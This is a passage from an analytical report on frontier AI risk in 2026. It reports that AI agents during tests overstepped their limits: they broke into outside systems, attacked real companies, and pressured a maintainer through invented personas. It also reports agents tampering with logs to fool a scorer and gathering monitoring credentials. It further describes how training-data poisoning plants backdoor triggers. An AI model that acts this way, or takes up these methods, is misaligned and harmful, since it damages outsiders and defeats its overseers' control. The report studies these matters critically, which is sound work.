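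The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend. By then OpenAI had found an administrator-level compromise of an internal service and revoked the agents' credentials. It did fix the flaws it knew about and report one to the software's maker, and the agents used a different flaw the second time. But the first break-in had shown that these agents would look for flaws, and the fixes kept them out for about a day. A court would want to know who approved the restart and how much that person knew. OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

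### Similar accidents elsewhere

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth, from January. In each case the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to access a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in its exercise, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

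On 5 August, Meta disclosed an incident in which its Muse Spark 1.1 model reached the internet during a test and attacked an outside organisation, as US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg two days later. Meta was the third major developer to report such a case, after Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Osmonbekov (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented fake people to pressure its volunteer maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found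 no resulting harm.

Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 23,500. Many of those runs may never have had a connection, so the rate among those that did could be much higher. In AISI's exercise, where every run had open internet access, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. That isn't a general rate either, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, and AISI had sometimes set up the task so that the model wrongly believed it couldn't be solved within the rules.

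Even if only one test in 23,500 goes badly, a company that runs 141,000 tests in a year should expect about six bad ones. A year of testing is not safe, even though any single test is quite safe. The year seems the right thing to judge, since that is what the company's executives decide to undertake.

The risk that a frontier model will attack outsiders' computers during testing is substantial, because such attacks have already happened. The harm has been fairly modest so far. Nobody was injured, and the victims mostly lost data, some records and a lot of staff time. But the limited harm was partly luck. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but when researchers re-ran it from the same point, it usually continued.

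### Were these ordinary security failures?

Some people think these incidents reveal little about AI. According to The News, Meta said that Irregular, the company running the test, had accidentally given the model internet access. ChannelWise reported that Irregular called the event a basic configuration error, not a sophisticated cyberattack or an escape. On this view, the developers left a dangerous tool connected to the internet, and the remedy is to disconnect it.

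There is good evidence that the test conditions were very different from those in which customers used the models. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. AISI deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. OpenAI found that the set-up it uses for ChatGPT can make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on the same kind of test.

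The explanation fits OpenAI's own incident less well. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they got out through previously undiscovered flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much an alignment failure as a security failure.

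In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers then re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident with different evidence. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged that it might be doing harm but usually attacked anyway, stopping only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to "recklessness" in the model, meaning a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. AISI similarly found in October, when it replayed its own scenario, that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often.

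A security failure explains how the models got out, but not why they then invented fake people and pestered a stranger. A spreadsheet program accidentally connected to the internet wouldn't do that. Blaming poor security doesn't help the developers much either. If routine precautions would have prevented the break-ins, the companies could easily have avoided the risk, which makes it harder to excuse.

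### Loss of control, and the case that AI is normal technology

The Hugging Face incident was arguably a small loss of control. Agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for 11 days without anyone there stopping them, but staff were able to shut the tests down once they noticed. In a catastrophic loss of control, developers would be unable to shut the systems down because the systems had become too capable, too widespread or too good at hiding what they were doing.

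Some of the behaviour in July looked like an early form of this. OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their own actions to get past the scorer. AISI's agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone challenged it in public. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. Axios reported that agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool on 19 July. Theorists have long predicted that AI systems would seek access, since it is useful for almost any goal.

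However, the agents were only trying to pass a test, and cheating on a test, even aggressively, is a long way from taking over the world. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents and no attempts to evade oversight.

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor give the most developed reasons to think that the gap won't close soon. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but expect it to take decades. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric motors, and hospitals and banks will also be slow to hand important work to AI. In the meantime, people can control it by familiar means, such as restricting access, auditing, monitoring and building in fail-safes. A system would also have to prove itself in minor jobs before anybody trusted it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor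 distinguish intelligence from power, which they say an AI gets mostly from people.

The summer's events partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. AISI's agent failed because a human reviewer was paying attention, and Hugging Face detected and contained its intruders without knowing who they were. The controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are also largely the ones the developers have since adopted or tightened.

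But the argument from slow adoption doesn't apply to AI companies, which are the fastest adopters of AI. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, offers no protection against an accident inside an AI company. The controls also held only by a narrow margin. AISI notes that in several cases, whether the worst outcome occurred depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

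None of this lets anyone measure the chance of a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may lock in useless rules, while those that wait for proof may get it too late. They also find that models now recognise tests more often. The catastrophic risk may well be substantial, but the case for it rests on forecasts about systems that don't exist yet.

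### What expert probabilities are worth

There is no track record from which to estimate the risk, so researchers have asked experts to guess. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those it contacted. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures.

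In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. They debated one another for months and could win prizes for persuasive arguments, but this barely narrowed the gap between the AI specialists and the superforecasters on the risk of extinction from AI. At the end, the specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

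These numbers are weak evidence. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting history. The answers also depend on the wording. When AI Impacts asked a different random group about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans failing to control AI, the median rose to 10%. One route to disaster can't be more likely than disaster by any route, so the respondents clearly weren't basing their answers on a careful model of the future.

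Superforecasters' track records come from questions that resolve within a year or two, and may not carry over to AI. In the same tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both surveys are several years old and, like Amodei's 25% estimate, cover AI as a whole.

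Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, argues that the disagreement about the risk is itself alarming. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, he says, the authorities would shut it at once. Engineers, however, know how bridges fail and could back up their numbers. A sceptic can reply that widely varying guesses about something nobody has observed mainly show that nobody knows how likely it is.

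Soares still has a point about the lower estimates. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about a one-in-20,000 chance of extinction each year. US nuclear regulators use one in 10,000 a year as a guideline for severe damage to a single reactor's core, an accident that might not kill anyone. So even this low estimate would be intolerable in another industry, if there were good reason to trust it. The surveys at least show that concern about extinction isn't confined to a fringe.

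### What the developers know

The second premise is easier to support, at least for AI in general. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement Pacing the Frontier. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI development, once AI automates the research, will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...".

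More than 1,100 people had signed the open letter at its launch, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. They were a small share of the workforce. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) passed on one estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed.

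Who signed matters more than how many, because the signatories include people who make the decisions. Dario Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the request as companies. None of these people can easily claim later that they had never considered the possibility of losing control of AI.

The statement doesn't include a call for any company to slow down now, though, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause, only the option of one. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but that failing to plan for one "would be negligent". Someone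 can believe all of that and still think today's models are safe enough to build, so the statement shouldn't be read as an admission that they aren't.

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the companies should stop training new models altogether.

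If that is accurate, the companies have the knowledge about specific models that a charge of recklessness requires. But the sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't establish what thousands of their colleagues think. Several employees also told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were. Samuel Marks of Anthropic had said the opposite in September, that the most senior people were the most worried. If the executives are out of touch, they look more negligent than reckless, unless they have deliberately avoided learning about the risks.

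Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed that there is a problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is true, so not releasing a dangerous model isn't enough to deal with the danger.

Some sceptics would dismiss all of this testimony as self-interested. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful, and strict safety rules tend to favour large companies over small rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of scaremongering to get regulation that would suit it. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that critics also dismissed Claude Mythos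 as marketing hype. But AISI tested the model and found it "a step up over previous frontier models" at hacking.

The suspicion that warnings of risk are publicity is reasonable for grand statements about superintelligence, which are easy for executives to make and make their work sound important. It is much less convincing for the incidents. OpenAI's disclosure led to a subpoena from Alabama and a lawsuit from California. Hugging Face had found the break-in and reported it to the police before OpenAI knew about it, and AISI has no model to sell. And if California is right that OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public, OpenAI was probably not using them for publicity.

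The best evidence of what developers know is their test results, which have become quite specific. After its incidents, Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 case and ran other models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. These two always said first that they thought the environment was simulated, which it was, so the 30% figure may overstate what they would do to a real target. Even so, the company that built these models has measured a specific danger in them. None of the three developers can now say, as one perhaps could in June 2026, that it hadn't expected a model under test to attack a stranger.

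## Whether speed adds to the risk

By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported that their models attacked outsiders during tests. Many critics say the companies are moving too fast to deal with dangers like this. "Too fast" can mean that models' abilities are growing quickly, that companies release new models often, or that testers get too little time with each one. Any of these can happen without the others, since a company could spend a year testing a highly capable model or release a minor update every week.

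Short testing is the most direct cause of risk, because the company releases the model with any faults it had no time to find. This assumes the company would have fixed those faults if it had known about them. Frequent releases are much less worrying in themselves. Ten small updates may well be safer than one big one, as long as someone checks each one properly.

Rapid growth in ability is harder to judge. A model that can hack into a bank is dangerous whether it arrives in 2027 or 2037, so slower progress helps only if people do something useful with the extra time. They probably would, since hospitals need time to update their software and legislatures can take years to pass a law. Rapid growth adds to the risk when abilities outpace defences, and many defences can't be hurried much.

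### How quickly evidence goes out of date

METR, one of the nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, publishes the best-known measure of this growth. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Over m months, that means growth by a factor of 2^(m/3.6):

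- Six weeks (about 1.4 months): 2^(1.4/3.6) ≈ 1.3
- Six months: 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

A finished model doesn't improve much while testers are examining it, although users may later find better ways to prompt it. But evidence about the company's best model goes out of date, because the company is training the next one in the meantime. If the length of tasks its best model can manage grows 1.3 times during a six-week test, that is fairly easy to allow for. But if the company reports on its risks every six months, its best model may be able to manage tasks three times as long by the next report.

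A company can deal with this by leaving a margin. Suppose it decides that a model with a 40-hour horizon would need much stronger safeguards. If its best model is at 20 hours, it would have 3.6 months to prepare, based on the trend. At ten hours, it would have a little over seven months.

The calculation is only as accurate as the estimated doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons were much less certain. The choice of models makes a bigger difference. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Depending on which figure is right, the time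 horizon could grow by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2 in six months.

Progress is also uneven, so the trend predicts a year of progress better than it predicts the next model. In January, Cotra forecast that the best model's horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The estimated horizon rose from about five hours to about 12, while a 3.6-month doubling time would have implied about eight. But the uncertainty range for the new estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the size of the jump was unclear.

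Development may also be speeding up. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for a study of how much AI is accelerating the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was about 1.3 to three times, and AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, thinks Anthropic has already passed it.

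Outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusion about how much AI R&D has sped up at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. But if METR is right, a fixed reporting interval that was adequate in 2025 now covers about twice as much progress as it did then.

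### What the time horizon leaves out

A model's 20-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, and the model usually finishes much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed started without prior context, as a new hire would. Most real jobs are messier, and models do considerably worse when someone judges the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

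Equal multiples of a time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. They found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But a horizon 3.2 times as long doesn't make a model 3.2 times as capable or as dangerous.

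In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. Naam compares estimates based on the chart with records of models' performance inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

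Naam's evidence is a good reason not to expect AI to replace whole research departments next year. It is less reassuring about accidents and misuse, because an unreliable model can still do a lot of damage. An employer needs a worker who nearly always succeeds, but a hacker can often try again. A model with an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time. Retrying helps less than that in practice. METR found that, on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

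The measure can't replace safety tests, because it doesn't show whether a model will misbehave or whether its safeguards work. A company could double its models' time horizon and still become safer if it also improved their behaviour enough. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, was both more capable and better behaved than its predecessor. A longer horizon is still a reason to repeat the safety tests.

### How often models come out, and how long testers get

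OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a limited release on 26 June 2026, and Astra followed ten weeks later. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was about the same. Almost three years separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, although OpenAI released smaller improvements in between. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 1.6 times between releases ten weeks apart and about tenfold between yearly releases. For a given rate of progress, more frequent releases therefore give testers smaller changes to examine each time.

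Evaluators have to start again with each release. METR says a single time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, even though the runs should need only about a day, because staff have to set up access, learn how the model behaves, fix broken tasks and check for cheating. Because its capacity is limited, METR has had to skip some releases. Its page has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon.

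No complete public record shows how long outside testers get, but the known testing periods are quite short. METR had GPT-4.5 for one week before its release in February 2025, and o3 for about three weeks before its release that April. Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch in February 2026. Apollo told Anthropic that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, because the model's output so often included remarks that it was being tested. OpenAI itself had the finished version of Astra for no more than four weeks before its release, so outside testers can't have had it for longer.

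In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety tests from months to days, under pressure from competitors. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. In 2024 *The Washington Post* had reported that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. That is plausible for tests that software can run and score, but automation doesn't help much in finding faults that nobody thought to test for.

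Access matters as well as time. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how the group became more confident in its assessment of GPT-5 because it could examine the model's reasoning and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions. Evaluators may learn more in a week with that access than in a month of sending prompts to a finished product. OpenAI has since promised to let outsiders assess models during training, which would give them more time. However, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, the company had named no partner and set no terms of access when it announced this in September.

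It is hard to find a serious accident that clearly happened because testers ran out of time. The break-ins of July 2026 happened during testing, so running more of the same tests would have given the models more chances to escape. But if OpenAI had investigated for longer before resuming its tests on 7 July, it might have found the flaw that let the agents out again.

### Why a race could make developers less careful

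A careful company could take longer, but a rival might then get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between zero and one. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

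After that, only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility towards the other teams. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. They all choose the same s, so each has a one-in-n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if it wins, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

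s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives a value above 1, everyone takes full precautions. With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, s is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Every team would prefer that all of them were more careful, but none gains by being more careful alone.

The calculation is different when teams know more. Here are the chances of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with μ = 2 throughout:

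| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility between teams raises the danger because a team that dreads its rivals' success will accept more risk to prevent it. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so each has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous. When all the teams' capabilities are public, the leader can use its lead to take more safety precautions, but extra teams usually shrink that lead.

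Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because it shows teams when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has to gamble on low safety, and two teams that know they are closely matched push each other to lower safety. But more knowledge sometimes reduces the danger. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone's capability is public. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and μ is high enough, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

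### How well the race model fits today's industry

Armstrong and colleagues assume one race with one winner. Today's companies release model after model, and so far no release has ended the competition. The assumption fits better if the first company to build self-improving AI would gain a permanent lead. Some people at the companies believe it would, but it's not clear that they are right.

In the race model, a disaster is also all or nothing, and only the winner can cause one. Neither is true of the accidents so far. Several developers had accidents in the same summer, and an AI model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible for OpenAI's. But these accidents were small enough to learn from, whereas the race model allows no second try.

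The formula c − s also oversimplifies the trade-off between safety and speed. Properly isolating a test from the internet costs little compared with a training run, and customers want models that do as they are told. Other precautions do take time. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks after the break-in, and longer testing delays a launch. Developers probably have the strongest incentive to cut corners on precautions like these.

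The race model also leaves out laws, lawsuits and agreements, all of which can discourage companies from cutting corners. In June 2026, OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the Trump administration had asked it to, according to McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. A company that considered only its position in the race would have had no reason to agree.

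Armstrong and colleagues thought that developers in 2013 knew almost nothing about anyone's capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores with every launch, so they know roughly how close their rivals are. This complicates the case for more openness, but a company can publish what it knows about its safeguards without revealing how far ahead it is.

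The race model's numbers shouldn't be taken as estimates, since nobody can measure e or μ. The model is useful because it shows how sensible people could end up taking a risk that none of them wants. Short testing might therefore come from competition rather than stupidity or malice. The reports about OpenAI in 2025 fit that explanation, but they don't settle whether competition excuses the companies.

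### Could going faster be safer?

Some people at the companies think the right kind of speed makes AI safer. Sam Altman argued in 2023 that releasing models gradually lets developers and the public learn from small mistakes before the stakes get higher. There is some evidence for this. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, a problem the company's tests hadn't caught. Users noticed almost at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

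However, some of OpenAI's own testers had already said that the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway. Learning from releases also works best for faults that users can see and a company can undo. Nobody can recall instructions for a biological weapon after the wrong person has read them. A slower, gradual release that starts with a few partners, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, gets some of the benefit at less risk.

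Another worry is that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in the scale of training when it ended. Suppose governments banned the largest training runs for a year. Factories would go on making chips and researchers would go on finding better methods, and developers could use all the new chips and methods at once when the ban ended. At the recent growth rate, the first new run might use five times as much computing power as the last one before the ban, and nobody would have experience with models in between.

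The jump would probably be smaller than that, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them. Even a full jump would only take developers to where they would have been without the pause, with an extra year for safety research. A long pause makes things worse only if the harm from the sudden jump outweighs the benefit of that extra year.

The effect of a delay also depends on which work stops. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang proposes a minimum test period before companies use new models internally, but would let training continue, partly to avoid a backlog of unused methods. None of this is a strong objection to two more weeks of testing, since time horizons grow by only about 9% in two weeks on METR's trend.

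The most hopeful reply is that better models help with defence. They can find flaws in software before criminals do, and METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and caught many cases of cheating. But defenders benefit only if they get the model early enough to fix the flaws it finds, which is a reason to delay public release.

AI may also speed up dangerous research more than safety research. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Much safety research depends on judgement, such as deciding whether a test measures the right thing. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that imbalance lasts, a company that lets AI accelerate all its research will get more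 capable models before it has good ways of testing them.

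## Whether the appetite for data adds to the risk

Critics also object to the data that companies use to train their models. GPT-6 Astra's training collection contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and people have read only a tiny part of it. Training on unread text might make a model more dangerous. It might also wrong the people who wrote the text, even if it makes the model no more dangerous, and critics often don't distinguish between these two harms.

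### Why models have needed more data

A model with a lot of parameters and few examples tends to memorise the examples instead of learning general patterns from them. In 2022, DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann worked out roughly how to balance the two, and arrived at about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At six operations per parameter for each token, a model with N parameters then needs:

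6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations

A developer with 100 times as much computing power should therefore train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. Computing power has recently grown fivefold each year, so the amount of text should grow by a factor of 2.2 each year (the square root of five).

Developers use far more text than the rule suggests, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. *Common Corpus* (2025) cites the extreme case of Alibaba's smallest Qwen 3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 3,000 times the recommended amount. GPT-3 used 300 billion tokens in 2020.

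Epoch AI estimates that language datasets have grown by a factor of 3.7 a year. If that growth had continued after Qwen 3 came out in April 2025, a leading model a year later would have used about 130 trillion tokens. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports 33 trillion for the company's largest model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish exact totals, so theirs may be higher, but the published figures no longer follow the trend.

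One likely reason is that good text is running short. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the useful stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A collection of 33 trillion tokens growing 3.7-fold each year would reach 300 trillion in about 20 months. Common Crawl alone holds more than 300 billion web pages and probably over 100 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), but much of that is duplicates and junk.

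Developers can stretch the supply by training on the same text several times. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that the penalty for having too little fresh text grows with the size of the model. They reduced the penalty by hiding random words in a second copy of each passage, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. That gain is useful, but it won't support many more years of growth.

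Synthetic data is another option. For example, a model can rewrite web pages that filters would otherwise discard. *RePro* (2025) notes that synthetic text for pre-training tends to be less varied than human writing and less faithful to it. A model trained carelessly on other models' output can gradually lose the rarer parts of human language, so DeepSeek filters mass-produced text out of its web data.

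Reinforcement learning depends much less on human text, because the model generates its own attempts at each task. Developers therefore need tasks as well as text, and tasks create different problems.

### Nobody has read it

A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 800,000 years to read 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words. No company can hire enough people to read all of this, so it has to rely on software, which does at least process every document.

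Even a small error rate in filtering software matters at this scale. If one in 100,000 documents in a collection of 30 billion contained something that shouldn't be there, the collection would have 300,000 bad documents. A filter that caught 99% of them would leave 3,000.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse among the nearly six billion image links in LAION-5B, a dataset developers had used to train image generators. LAION, the nonprofit behind it, withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in 2024. Thiel could find the images only because LAION had published the links, and nobody outside OpenAI can run the same check on Astra's data.

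Models can also repeat private information. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began reciting its training data, including a real person's contact details, and the researchers extracted over 10,000 passages for about $200. Models memorise text more readily when it is repeated in training, so training several times on scarce data could make this worse. Developers can reduce the problem by removing duplicates and training models not to recite, though the ChatGPT attack succeeded despite that sort of training.

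These are serious harms to particular people, but leaked phone numbers don't make a catastrophe much more likely. Unread data adds more to that risk if someone has planted something in it, or if the model learns from it how to make a weapon.

### Can outsiders corrupt it?

Anyone can publish a web page, and a developer's crawler may collect it as training data. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger phrase. As few as 250 were enough at every size, although the largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

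Before this, people generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make huge collections safer. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a bigger collection gives no protection and is harder to check. But gibberish is easy to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

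Later experiments tested more harmful behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters, then turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. The poison made up 0.1% of the pre-training text, and all the later training used clean data. Much of the poison was ordinary-looking prose, such as notes on software changes, which mentioned that folders with "anthropic" in their names called for a certain command. The command downloaded and ran whatever program the attacker had put online.

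The backdoor survived the later training. In 32 tries at each request that mentioned such a folder, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of the requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With a trigger made of rare symbols, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. The poisoned models behaved normally on requests without a trigger and scored as well as clean models on standard tests. A company could therefore test such a model quite thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

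However, 0.1% of the text in this experiment was 100 million tokens. The same share of a 33-trillion-token collection would be 33 billion, far more than anyone could slip in unnoticed. The attack also worked occasionally on the largest model when the poison was 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens, which an attacker could easily write. It isn't known whether 500,000 tokens would also be enough for a frontier model, or whether the amount would have to grow with the collection.

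The evidence on size is mixed too. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes planting comments in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. Later training on clean data removed more of the effect in larger models. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of it, while the 709-million and 1.3-billion models kept under 15%. A mild preference may be easier to train away than a definite rule about what to type. All these models are tiny by frontier standards, so neither trend is a safe guide to Astra.

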